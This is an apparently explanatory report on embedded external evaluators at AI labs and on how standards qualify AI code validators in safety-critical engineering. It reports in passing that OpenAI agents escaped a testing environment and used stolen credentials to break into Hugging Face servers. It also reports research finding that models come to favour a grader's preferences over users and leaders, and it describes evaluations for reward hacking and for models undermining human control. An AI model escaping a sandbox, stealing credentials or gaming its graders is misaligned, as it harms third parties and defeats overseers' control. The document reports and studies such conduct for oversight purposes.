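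Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* dates the assessment to 9 July 2026. The same month, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Apollo Research says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a model's final version could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls, which outsiders can't assess by testing the model alone. It wants assessors to work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to do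 the work itself, but anyone who tests only a finished model can't catch an incident that arises earlier in development.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything about its safety work, because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see this information privately and publish their conclusions.

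Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

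Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, was not meaningfully independent and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

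The objection about authority is stronger, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Friendships could make an evaluator gentler, but published findings help outsiders judge whether that has happened. METR has since published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. It led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR can evidently publish findings that cause concern, though one report can't show whether it always would.

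Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Under Anthropic's own conditions for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

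### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published principles for assessors later that month, including time to fix findings before publication. A delay is sensible for a security weakness that criminals could exploit, but it could also keep a finding from the public until after the affected model's release.

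In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Their assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether tests can provoke such behaviour. They will also look for it during internal use and ask whether it would be detectable from a model's reasoning.
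- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can examine saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the results of OpenAI's monitoring. Within agreed limits, it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a six-week pilot beginning in early December. It will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task.
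- Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

METR's assignment includes searching for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can search the underlying records, not just verify what a tool has flagged.

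Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI suggests why this is worthwhile. They found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the preferences of the grader that scores their work over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. The finding concerns language models, not cars, but it makes the worry about Waymo's Driver learning to satisfy its Critic more plausible.

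Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected evaluations, many records of earlier tests and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends.

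Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can see the report before publication and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if those restrictions materially affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

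Apollo has similar rights to explain the limits of its work. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

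Critics told NPR that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

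OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomed the work and the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

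### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had already had a dispute over who may speak to assessors. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company confirmed it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

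The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He was the technical contact for outside evaluators on that investigation and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

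OpenAI has not publicly specified what the researchers shared or which rules they broke, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, including someone who works on safety. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who was right. The three said communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement at OpenAI. If colleagues now hesitate to speak to assessors, the assessors will lose some of the help Von Arx described. Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had similar fears about reporting pressure on them.

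### Who can stop a release

The reviewers with the best view of the evidence are often not the ones who can refuse a release.

| Reviewer | Independence | Evidence available | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's method owners | Employees reporting on methods they oversee | Detailed results from their own methods | They advise those who decide |
| Waymo's Safety Board | A body within the company | Reports, a recommendation and access to experts | Yes |
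| Ford's veteran engineers | Employees without daily production duties | Designs before they reach the factory | Not stated |
| Saha at Stellantis | Manager of the project he reviews | The car's behaviour on the road | Not stated |
| METR at Anthropic | Outside nonprofit with some social ties to AI company staff | Employee-like access to internal systems | None announced |
| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Outside organisations working under OpenAI's access rules | Selected models, tests and training records | None announced |

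Waymo's Safety Board has the clearest authority, but it belongs to the company whose product it approves. METR is more independent of Anthropic than the board is of Waymo, and it may see more raw evidence than many senior managers do. It can warn the public, but Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its own models. The lane-keeping supplier could combine some of these strengths by letting an outside assessor open any file and requiring the release board to wait for the assessor's answer.

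The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board gets evidence that the public won't see. Transluce's terms don't specify what the committee must do with that evidence. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI was using only internally, it could tell the committee but couldn't publish the result.

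## When a tool's verdict may stand without human review

Tool qualification could in principle let engineers rely on an AI validator's verdict without checking it. A team qualifies a tool for a particular use, so the same validator might need no qualification on one project and extensive evidence on another.

The amount of evidence needed to rely on a tool depends on what a tool error could do to the product and whether another step would catch it. For an AI validator, that step has usually been review by a person.

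### Tool confidence in cars

Under ISO 26262, as the software company Model Engineering Solutions describes it, a team first classifies its tools, then qualifies those whose class requires it. To classify a tool, the team first assesses tool impact, which is whether a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one already there. The team then estimates tool error detection, the chance that something else in the process would prevent or catch the tool's error. Together, these determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

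| Could a tool error affect the product? | Chance of catching it elsewhere | Level | Must the team qualify the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Yes, with the strongest evidence |

Validas, a company that sells tool qualification, explains that TCL1 means the team shouldn't trust the tool and must check what it produces, even though the rating looks like a good mark. If that means reading thousands of lines of code, TCL1 can cost more than qualifying the tool. Validas profits when customers reach that conclusion, but it is right that the checking costs money.

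Validas also compares two tools used to build AI systems. A tool that trains a model can often stay at TCL1, because later checks will probably reveal a badly trained model. A tool that evaluates whether the model is good enough typically belongs at TCL3, because its errors can hide defects just before release. An AI validator used near the end of a project poses the same risk.

ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool. A team can point to successful earlier use, evaluate how the vendor developed the tool, test the tool against its requirements, or choose one developed to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool on a function rated A or B, ISO 26262 favours earlier use and evaluation of the vendor's process. For C or D, it favours testing the tool and development to a safety standard. The lane-keeping supplier's assumption about drivers' attention could move a hazard from D to B, which would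 also affect the evidence the supplier needs for its tools.

### Aircraft and the second criterion

In aviation, DO-178C determines whether a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, specifies the evidence required to qualify it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts this method as one way, but not the only way, to satisfy the agency's regulations.

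DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator. It could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a check and could miss an error, where the team also uses the result to drop or reduce some other check or development step.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error, where the team claims credit only for the check the tool performs.

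The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the team stops doing. For example, a static analyser, which examines code without running it, might look for places where the code could divide by zero. If the team uses the result only to complete that part of its code review, criterion 3 applies. If the team also deletes the tests that would have provoked a division by zero, criterion 2 applies, because an error that the analyser misses and the tests might have caught can now reach the aircraft.

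Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, describes DO-178C as a series of verification filters, each of which may catch errors that the others missed. If a team removes a filter other than the one a tool automates, on the grounds that the tool has made it useless, it has to qualify the tool at TQL-4 instead of TQL-5 for software at levels A and B. At levels C and D, removing the filter doesn't raise the qualification level.

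TQL-4 requires substantially more evidence than TQL-5. At TQL-5, the company using the tool writes down what it needs the tool to do, installs the tool where engineers will use it, and tests it there. The company must also validate those needs by checking that they are complete and relevant to the credit it wants. It doesn't need evidence about how the vendor built the tool. TQL-4 adds a description of every function in the tool, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool complies with its own requirements. Much of this additional evidence can come only from the vendor.

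Pothon notes that a company that can't get the missing evidence can either qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep the other check, or produce the evidence itself. The first option is attractive for an AI validator, since the supplier could still use the tool but could not cancel tests just because the tool found no problems.

A tool doesn't need to be qualified if the team verifies its output by the normal means. Many aircraft projects never qualify their compiler, because they test the program it produces. In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon (2015) adds that one tool can check another's output if the team qualifies the checking tool. He argues that using two unqualified tools to check the same work earns no credit, and that adding more would not help (n × 0 = 0). He acknowledges that authorities have sometimes accepted two such tools for simple jobs, such as comparing two files.

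### The general standard and the AI report

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Industrial plants use it directly, and ISO 26262 is an adaptation of it for cars. Among the schemes that Ibrahim and Durak compare, it is the one that sorts development tools into three classes:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can end up in the running software. A text editor for requirements is an example.
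- T2 tools support testing or verification. They can miss a fault but can't create one in the software.
- T3 tools produce something that contributes to the running software, as a compiler or code generator does.

An AI validator that only reports faults is T2, whether or not a person reads the code afterwards. Human review matters at the next step, when the team must assess how heavily it relies on its T2 and T3 tools and how their failures could affect the software. Tools in both classes must also have a specification or documentation that clearly defines their behaviour, and the team needs evidence that each T3 tool conforms to it.

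None of these schemes was designed with AI in mind. A technical report from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) does cover AI, including AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. It assigns each application a usage level. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside the safety system, A1 if decisions are automated and A2 if they are not. B1 and B2 divide AI used only in development in the same way. C covers AI with an indirect effect on safety, and D covers AI with no effect on safety.

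Validas places AI agents that develop and verify systems in level B1 if they make automated decisions that influence code or tests, and in the less critical level B2 if they merely assist engineers. The boundaries are not sharp, because Validas also gives testing as an example of level C. The certification company Nemko points out that the report is guidance, with no mandatory requirements. A supplier that has settled on B1 still has to turn to ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 to determine what evidence it needs.

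### One AI reviewer with and without a person after it

The lane-keeping function shows how much difference a human reviewer makes. An AI validator checks the code that limits steering torque against the requirement and reports any faults. In the first arrangement, a competent colleague then reads every line, judges the code independently of the AI's verdict, and can reject it.

Under ISO 26262, the validator has tool impact because it could fail to catch that the limit on leftward torque is missing. But the colleague has a good chance of noticing the omission, so the supplier can argue for high confidence in error detection. That puts the validator at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), so the supplier doesn't have to qualify it. The supplier keeps the colleague's review record and a note explaining the classification.

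Now the supplier reassigns the colleague. The tool's impact is unchanged, but the supplier needs another reason to think that a person or another check would catch an error the tool misses. Tests written by a person from the requirement might justify medium detection and TCL2. In the invented pipeline, however, the generator writes the tests, and they use only positive torques. Test drives in the complete car would cover only a few situations. Detection is therefore low or unknown, which gives TCL3.

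If the function is rated D, the supplier would probably have to test the validator, which wasn't necessary while the colleague was reading the code. It would specify the faults that the validator must report, including the one-sided torque comparison, and plant them in code written in many different styles. It would then run the validator on these samples and on sound code, investigate every missed fault, and check how the tool handles unusual inputs.

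The same change looks different under the other schemes. The aviation row below supposes that similar code runs in an aircraft at level A.

| Scheme | A colleague reads every line | The AI verdict stands alone | The AI verdict also replaces some tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3, or TCL2 with good independent tests | TCL3 |
| DO-178C, level A | No qualification | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | Criterion 2, TQL-4 |
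| IEC 61508 | T2, light reliance | T2, heavy reliance | T2, heavier reliance |
| ISO/IEC report, on Validas's reading | B2 | B1 | B1 |

DO-178C requires only the lowest qualification level for a tool that replaces the human code reviewer, even on the most critical software. The standard is this lenient because other checks are supposed to remain, including tests based on the requirements, which someone other than the programmer has to write. If AI tools have taken over those checks as well, much of the justification for the leniency is gone.

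A supplier that classifies its tools one at a time could end up with no qualified tools and no human review. It could excuse the generator from qualification because the validator would catch its errors, and excuse the validator because the tests would catch whatever it missed, even though the generator wrote those tests. Each decision sounds reasonable on its own, but at least one step in the chain needs a qualified tool or a competent human reviewer.

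Whether a supplier belongs in the first column also depends on what the colleague actually does. If the colleague reads only the lines the validator flagged, the supplier belongs in the second column, regardless of its paperwork.

### Why language models are hard to qualify

Conventional tools are predictable enough for these procedures. An ordinary static analyser gives the same answer each time, changes only when the team installs a new version, and has a manual that lists its checks. A language model differs in all three respects.

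The validator's output can vary even when its input doesn't, so one successful test shows that it can catch the one-sided comparison, but not that it will do so every time. The supplier would have to repeat each test often enough to estimate a miss rate, then decide what rate it could accept. The car and aircraft tool rules are little help with that decision because they are based on the assumption that a tool either performs its function or has a defect.

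Updating a tool can invalidate the evidence for trusting it. Under ISO 26262, a record of successful use counts only for the version that was used. The FAA's guidance calls for an impact analysis when a tool or its operating environment changes. The vendor of a conventional tool can list the functions it changed, but a vendor that retrains a language model may not know which kinds of fault the model has become worse at finding. If the supplier uses the model over the internet, the vendor may also withdraw the version that the supplier tested.

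A chat window makes it easy for engineers to use a checking tool to write code. If an engineer asks the validator to correct the torque comparison and it rewrites the line, the tool has contributed code to the product. In aviation, that moves it from criterion 3 to criterion 1, and at level A from TQL-5 to TQL-1. Under IEC 61508, it moves from T2 to T3.

The hardest problem is the lack of a complete specification. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour. This lack and their opaque reasoning make hazard analysis very difficult and limit what testing can achieve. The report mostly concerns AI in nuclear operations, but the point also applies to tools. TQL-4 requires a description of every function in the tool,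 and nobody can write one for a general-purpose language model. The report also names generative AI that writes and tests software as a particular concern. It expects bought-in products to contain more and more AI-written code, so a nuclear operator could face the problem without using such a tool itself.

Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gives an example of why a specification is so elusive. Ji gave Claude a sample engineering model of a car, a structured description that software can read. The model required the car to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres and assumed a poor road. Claude noticed that this would take a deceleration of about 3.9 times gravity, more than tyres can achieve on any surface, and that the model included no reason for the 10-metre limit.

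The finding was valuable, but the physics came from Claude's training, not the engineering record. Ji argues that another version of the tool or a different prompt would produce a different answer, and that the record gives no basis for choosing between them. Ji tried only one AI system, so did not measure this. Still, nobody had specified that the tool should compare stopping distances with tyre grip, and the supplier can't claim credit for a check it never defined.

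### Freezing, narrowing and adding a checker

The simplest remedy is to freeze the model. The supplier would keep one version on its own computers, with fixed instructions and settings, and repeat its tests before changing anything. This deals with unannounced updates and reduces variation, but a frozen validator could still make the same error every time, such as missing the leftward limit. When models improve quickly, the supplier would also have to choose between keeping an old tool that has evidence to support it and switching to a better one that doesn't yet.

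A second remedy is to narrow the task. The supplier could have the validator report every place where the code limits a signed quantity in only one direction, rather than judge whether the code is correct. The supplier can test that requirement by varying the programming style, names and units and including borderline cases, much as Validas recommends for checking software that calculates accuracy scores. The credit would cover only that check, and a person would still have to review everything else.

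Once a supplier has defined a task precisely enough to qualify an AI validator for it, a programmer may be able to write a conventional tool that does the same job and is easier to qualify. Language models are most useful for loosely defined tasks, such as spotting an implausible stopping distance, but qualification is hardest for those tasks.

The third remedy, which suits a language model used as a generator, leaves the model unqualified and checks its output with a qualified conventional tool. Pothon reports that this has worked for conventional generators of configuration files and databases, where engineers can define the correct output exactly. For source code, he expects a combination of qualified tools, manual reviews and analyses. The team must also keep all its tests, because checking an unqualified generator's output earns less credit than qualifying the generator. Formal proof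 tools can extend what the checker covers, but only within the limits of their specification.

Confirming a tool's output with a conventional checker works less well when the tool is an AI validator. If the validator reports that the code fails to limit a torque of minus 5 newton-metres, an ordinary test can confirm the fault in a second, but if it reports nothing, the checker has nothing to confirm. The supplier worries mainly about missed faults, and this arrangement helps with those only if the conventional checker could have found them anyway.

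A fourth idea, which Pothon presents as his own view, is that two sufficiently different tools, each qualified at TQL-5, might replace a single TQL-4 tool for level A or B software. That could help when a vendor won't release its development records, although Pothon thinks the benefits of such schemes are generally very low. The supplier would also have to show that the tools don't share a source of error, which is hard for two models whose training it can't inspect.

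### Whether people should keep the final decision

Many engineers would rather not let any AI verdict stand without human review. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Limiting AI/ML Tools To Ensure Physical AI Safety, Security*, Rajesh Velegalati of the design software company Keysight EDA says teams should treat AI tools as development tools and test how they use them. He wants outputs to be reproducible and auditable, and people to define the goals and risks and give the final sign-off. Ransalu Senanayake, a robotics researcher at Arizona State University, argues that a machine can't audit alone because it doesn't share human values. His auditing tool searches for ways a model can fail, and a person then decides which failures matter.

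Senanayake's argument is strongest where someone has to judge what is acceptable, but checking whether a torque limit works in both directions doesn't require a value judgment. Velegalati's demand for human sign-off is broader, but a release board's signature on a summary wouldn't change the tool's classification, because people have to check the work itself to justify TCL1.

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how observable that work is, rather than giving one answer for all AI tools. They compare the precautions for these uses with those for traditional engineering automation. They conclude that the models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without safeguards.

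Thomas and Wagner's classification helps to separate cases that look alike. A validator has little autonomy when it comments on code beside a human reviewer and a lot when it approves the code automatically, even if the model and the code are identical. They also warn of two opposite mistakes, relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason. A blanket ban on AI verdicts, for example, could let through faults that the validator would have caught and tired reviewers miss.

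The DO-330 committee took a similar view more than a decade ago. According to Pothon, it considered tools potentially more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis and wanted to encourage their use. But it required assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. That condition could allow an AI verdict to stand, whereas Idaho National Laboratory allows only a human to be the independent reviewer. To meet the condition, a supplier needs to know how dependable its human reviewers were.

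Another position is that the rules already allow AI assistance if qualified people verify the output. An engineer may use any unqualified tool to draft code or suggest faults if the ordinary review and tests follow. The team would need to record which work came from AI and whether someone has reviewed it, so that no one mistakes an unchecked draft for finished work. Companies can do this now, without a new theory of how to qualify a language model.

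The drawback of full human verification is how much engineers have to read. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (October 2026) described a European project with more than 50 partners that expects AI eventually to support up to 80% of engineering tasks. Jan Reich, who leads safety engineering at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute in the project, said there was little point in developing software much faster if the safety case lagged months behind. His institute is still investigating how engineers can review and correct AI results efficiently. If it finds no way to do so, companies will be tempted to keep claiming full human verification while quietly doing less of it.

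### Regulators' positions and the drafts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nearly endorses that position. In a September 2026 discussion paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that AI tools may not require qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A reviewer who only samples the code hasn't verified it fully, and the engineer who directed the generator probably wouldn't count as independent.

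This is a statement of approach, not a binding rule. EASA has not finished its detailed work on AI tools. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of a programme running from 2024 to 2027. EASA's first proposed AI rules, from November 2025, concern the trustworthiness of AI systems in aviation more broadly. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Separately, EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a draft of its latest concept paper, which extends its guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation.

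The FAA appears to have no separate policy on AI tools that manufacturers use to develop aircraft software, so its general guidance on tool qualification still applies. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* mainly addresses AI in aircraft, but two of its principles support this approach: favour existing aviation safety requirements unless they prove inadequate, and treat AI as a tool, not a person. The roadmap also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, which supports the case for freezing an AI validator. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's employees and contractors, and had a cancellation date of March 2026.

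Standards committees are working on more specific rules. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the status of the main documents in June 2026. The one most relevant to AI validators is ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to the British standards body BSI, its scope includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions.

| Document | Status | What it offers on AI development tools |
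|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | In force as an accepted method | General tool rules, with nothing specific to AI |
| ISO 26262 | In force | General tool rules, with nothing specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, not binding | Usage levels for AI in development |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | Refers to tool confidence under ISO 26262 |
| EASA's proposed AI rules | Proposal from November 2025 | Broader rules on trustworthy AI in aviation |
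| EASA's concept paper, issue 3 | Draft, with comments closed in August 2026 | General guidance on AI assurance |
| ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI | Unpublished in June 2026, planned for the end of the year | Mainly concerns products that contain AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft in June 2026 | An appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools |

The appendix to TS 22440 is the most likely place for a direct answer to the lane-keeping supplier's question. For now, a supplier that wants an AI tool's verdict to stand without human review has to base its case on clauses written for conventional tools and persuade its assessor that the evidence is strong enough.

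## How well AI validators find faults

In two studies published in October 2026, the best AI validators missed 22% and 28% of the known faults in real code. Neither study focused on safety-critical software, but a supplier that wants an AI verdict accepted without human review would need to show its assessor much better evidence than this.

### From a code change to a verdict

An AI validator for code usually receives a proposed change, a short description of its purpose and access to the rest of the program. In a safety project, it would also receive the requirement the code must meet. Written instructions, sometimes with a scoring rubric, specify which kinds of fault to look for and how to rank them. Most validators can search and open files, and some can run the code. They return a list of findings, each with a location, severity and explanation, or report that they found nothing wrong.

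*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) reports how ten models looked for faults. The models spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code, but running code sometimes exposed faults. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the program on them. The program could extract an ID from only two of the nine livestream pages the model tested.

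The description of a change can mislead a validator. In one case from the browser automation tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the code was supposed to do. This is a particular risk when a generator writes both the code and its description. The lane-keeping supplier could reduce this risk by giving the validator the original requirement and withholding the generator's explanation.

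### Why accuracy misleads

The miss rate is the share of faults that a checker fails to report. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it reports as faulty. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the two and is a poor measure when faults are rare.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 functions, of which 100 contain a fault. Three imaginary validators check them all:

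| Validator | Faults caught | Miss rate | Sound functions flagged | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 99% |
| Reports only clear problems | 70 | 30% | 495 | 5% | about 95% |
| Reports every suspicion | 95 | 5% | 1,980 | 20% | about 80% |

The useless validator has the best accuracy. The second gives people 565 reports to read, and 70 of them are real. The third misses only five faults, but more than 95% of its 2,075 reports are false. People who have to read that many may start to dismiss the real ones.

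Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that code review agents designed to find every hidden issue could bury useful findings among spurious ones. A supplier therefore can't judge a validator by its miss rate alone, because a tool can lower that rate by flagging more issues.

### Tests on real bugs

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench for their study from bugs that people found in real projects. Some came from human reviewers' comments before a project accepted a change, and others from problems reported and fixed later. The researchers traced each bug to the change that introduced it and asked an AI validator to review that change, without revealing that it contained a bug. Three AI judges then compared the validator's findings with the known bug. The researchers checked a sample of 40 bugs themselves and considered 37 to be real and detectable.

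Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 open-source changes within the first five findings of each review. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The model caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure matters more to a company that keeps its human reviewers, since it wants the tool to catch what they miss.

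These figures go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 model in the comparison, caught 47.7%, so the best result rose by 24 percentage points in five months.

The tools' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from two very large private code repositories. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private code. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the program behaves when it runs. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. A carmaker's code is also private and full of local conventions, so the lower scores are probably a better guide for the lane-keeping supplier.

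In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on security flaws. Their collection, SecPRBench, has 265 flaws from nine widely used projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including the Firefox browser. They confirmed most of the flaws by checking that an attack failed before the change that introduced the flaw, succeeded after it and failed again after the repair.

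Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. The differences among these four were not statistically significant. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%.

A third study, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), reported much lower scores. It tested nine systems on 174 defects from 11 open-source Python projects, and the best one caught about a third of them.

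| Collection | Published | Faults | Best tool tested | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, open-source part | October 2026 | 1,000 bugs | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% |
| SecPRBench | October 2026 | 265 security flaws | Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| CR-Bench-v2 | November 2026 | 174 defects | GPT-5-mini | 33.7% |

The low score in CR-Bench-v2 probably reflects the tools tested as well as the defects they had to find. The tools used older models in simpler set-ups, which either reviewed the change in one pass or criticised and revised their own first attempt. The two best systems caught 46% and 49% of high-severity defects but only about a quarter of medium-severity ones.

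Knowing which model a validator uses is not enough to establish its miss rate. In the CRBugBench study, raising the small model GPT-5.6 luna from its lowest reasoning effort to its highest increased the share of bugs it caught from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. In SecPRBench, OpenAI's security review plugin lowered the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security review set-up raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost. A supplier therefore has to measure the miss rate of the exact combination of model, instructions, tools and settings it plans to use.

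### The right file and the wrong diagnosis

SecPRBench gave credit only to findings that explained the cause of a flaw. In 68% of the misses, the validator reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to the data transfer program curl left part of a request pointing at memory that the program releases when the connection closes. All eight models reported something about the file with this flaw, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, and the three GPT models described a logic error.

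A wrong diagnosis can be as harmful as missing the fault. Suppose the lane-keeping validator flags the torque function because a number might grow too large for its variable, when the real fault is that steering to the left has no limit. A developer enlarges the variable and closes the report. The limit is still missing, even though the records show that the tool flagged the right function and that someone responded.

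Studies that score only the location of a finding can make a validator look better than it is. SecPRBench also asked the models to review repaired versions of the changes. Scoring by location alone would have credited about three in four of those reviews with finding a flaw that was no longer there.

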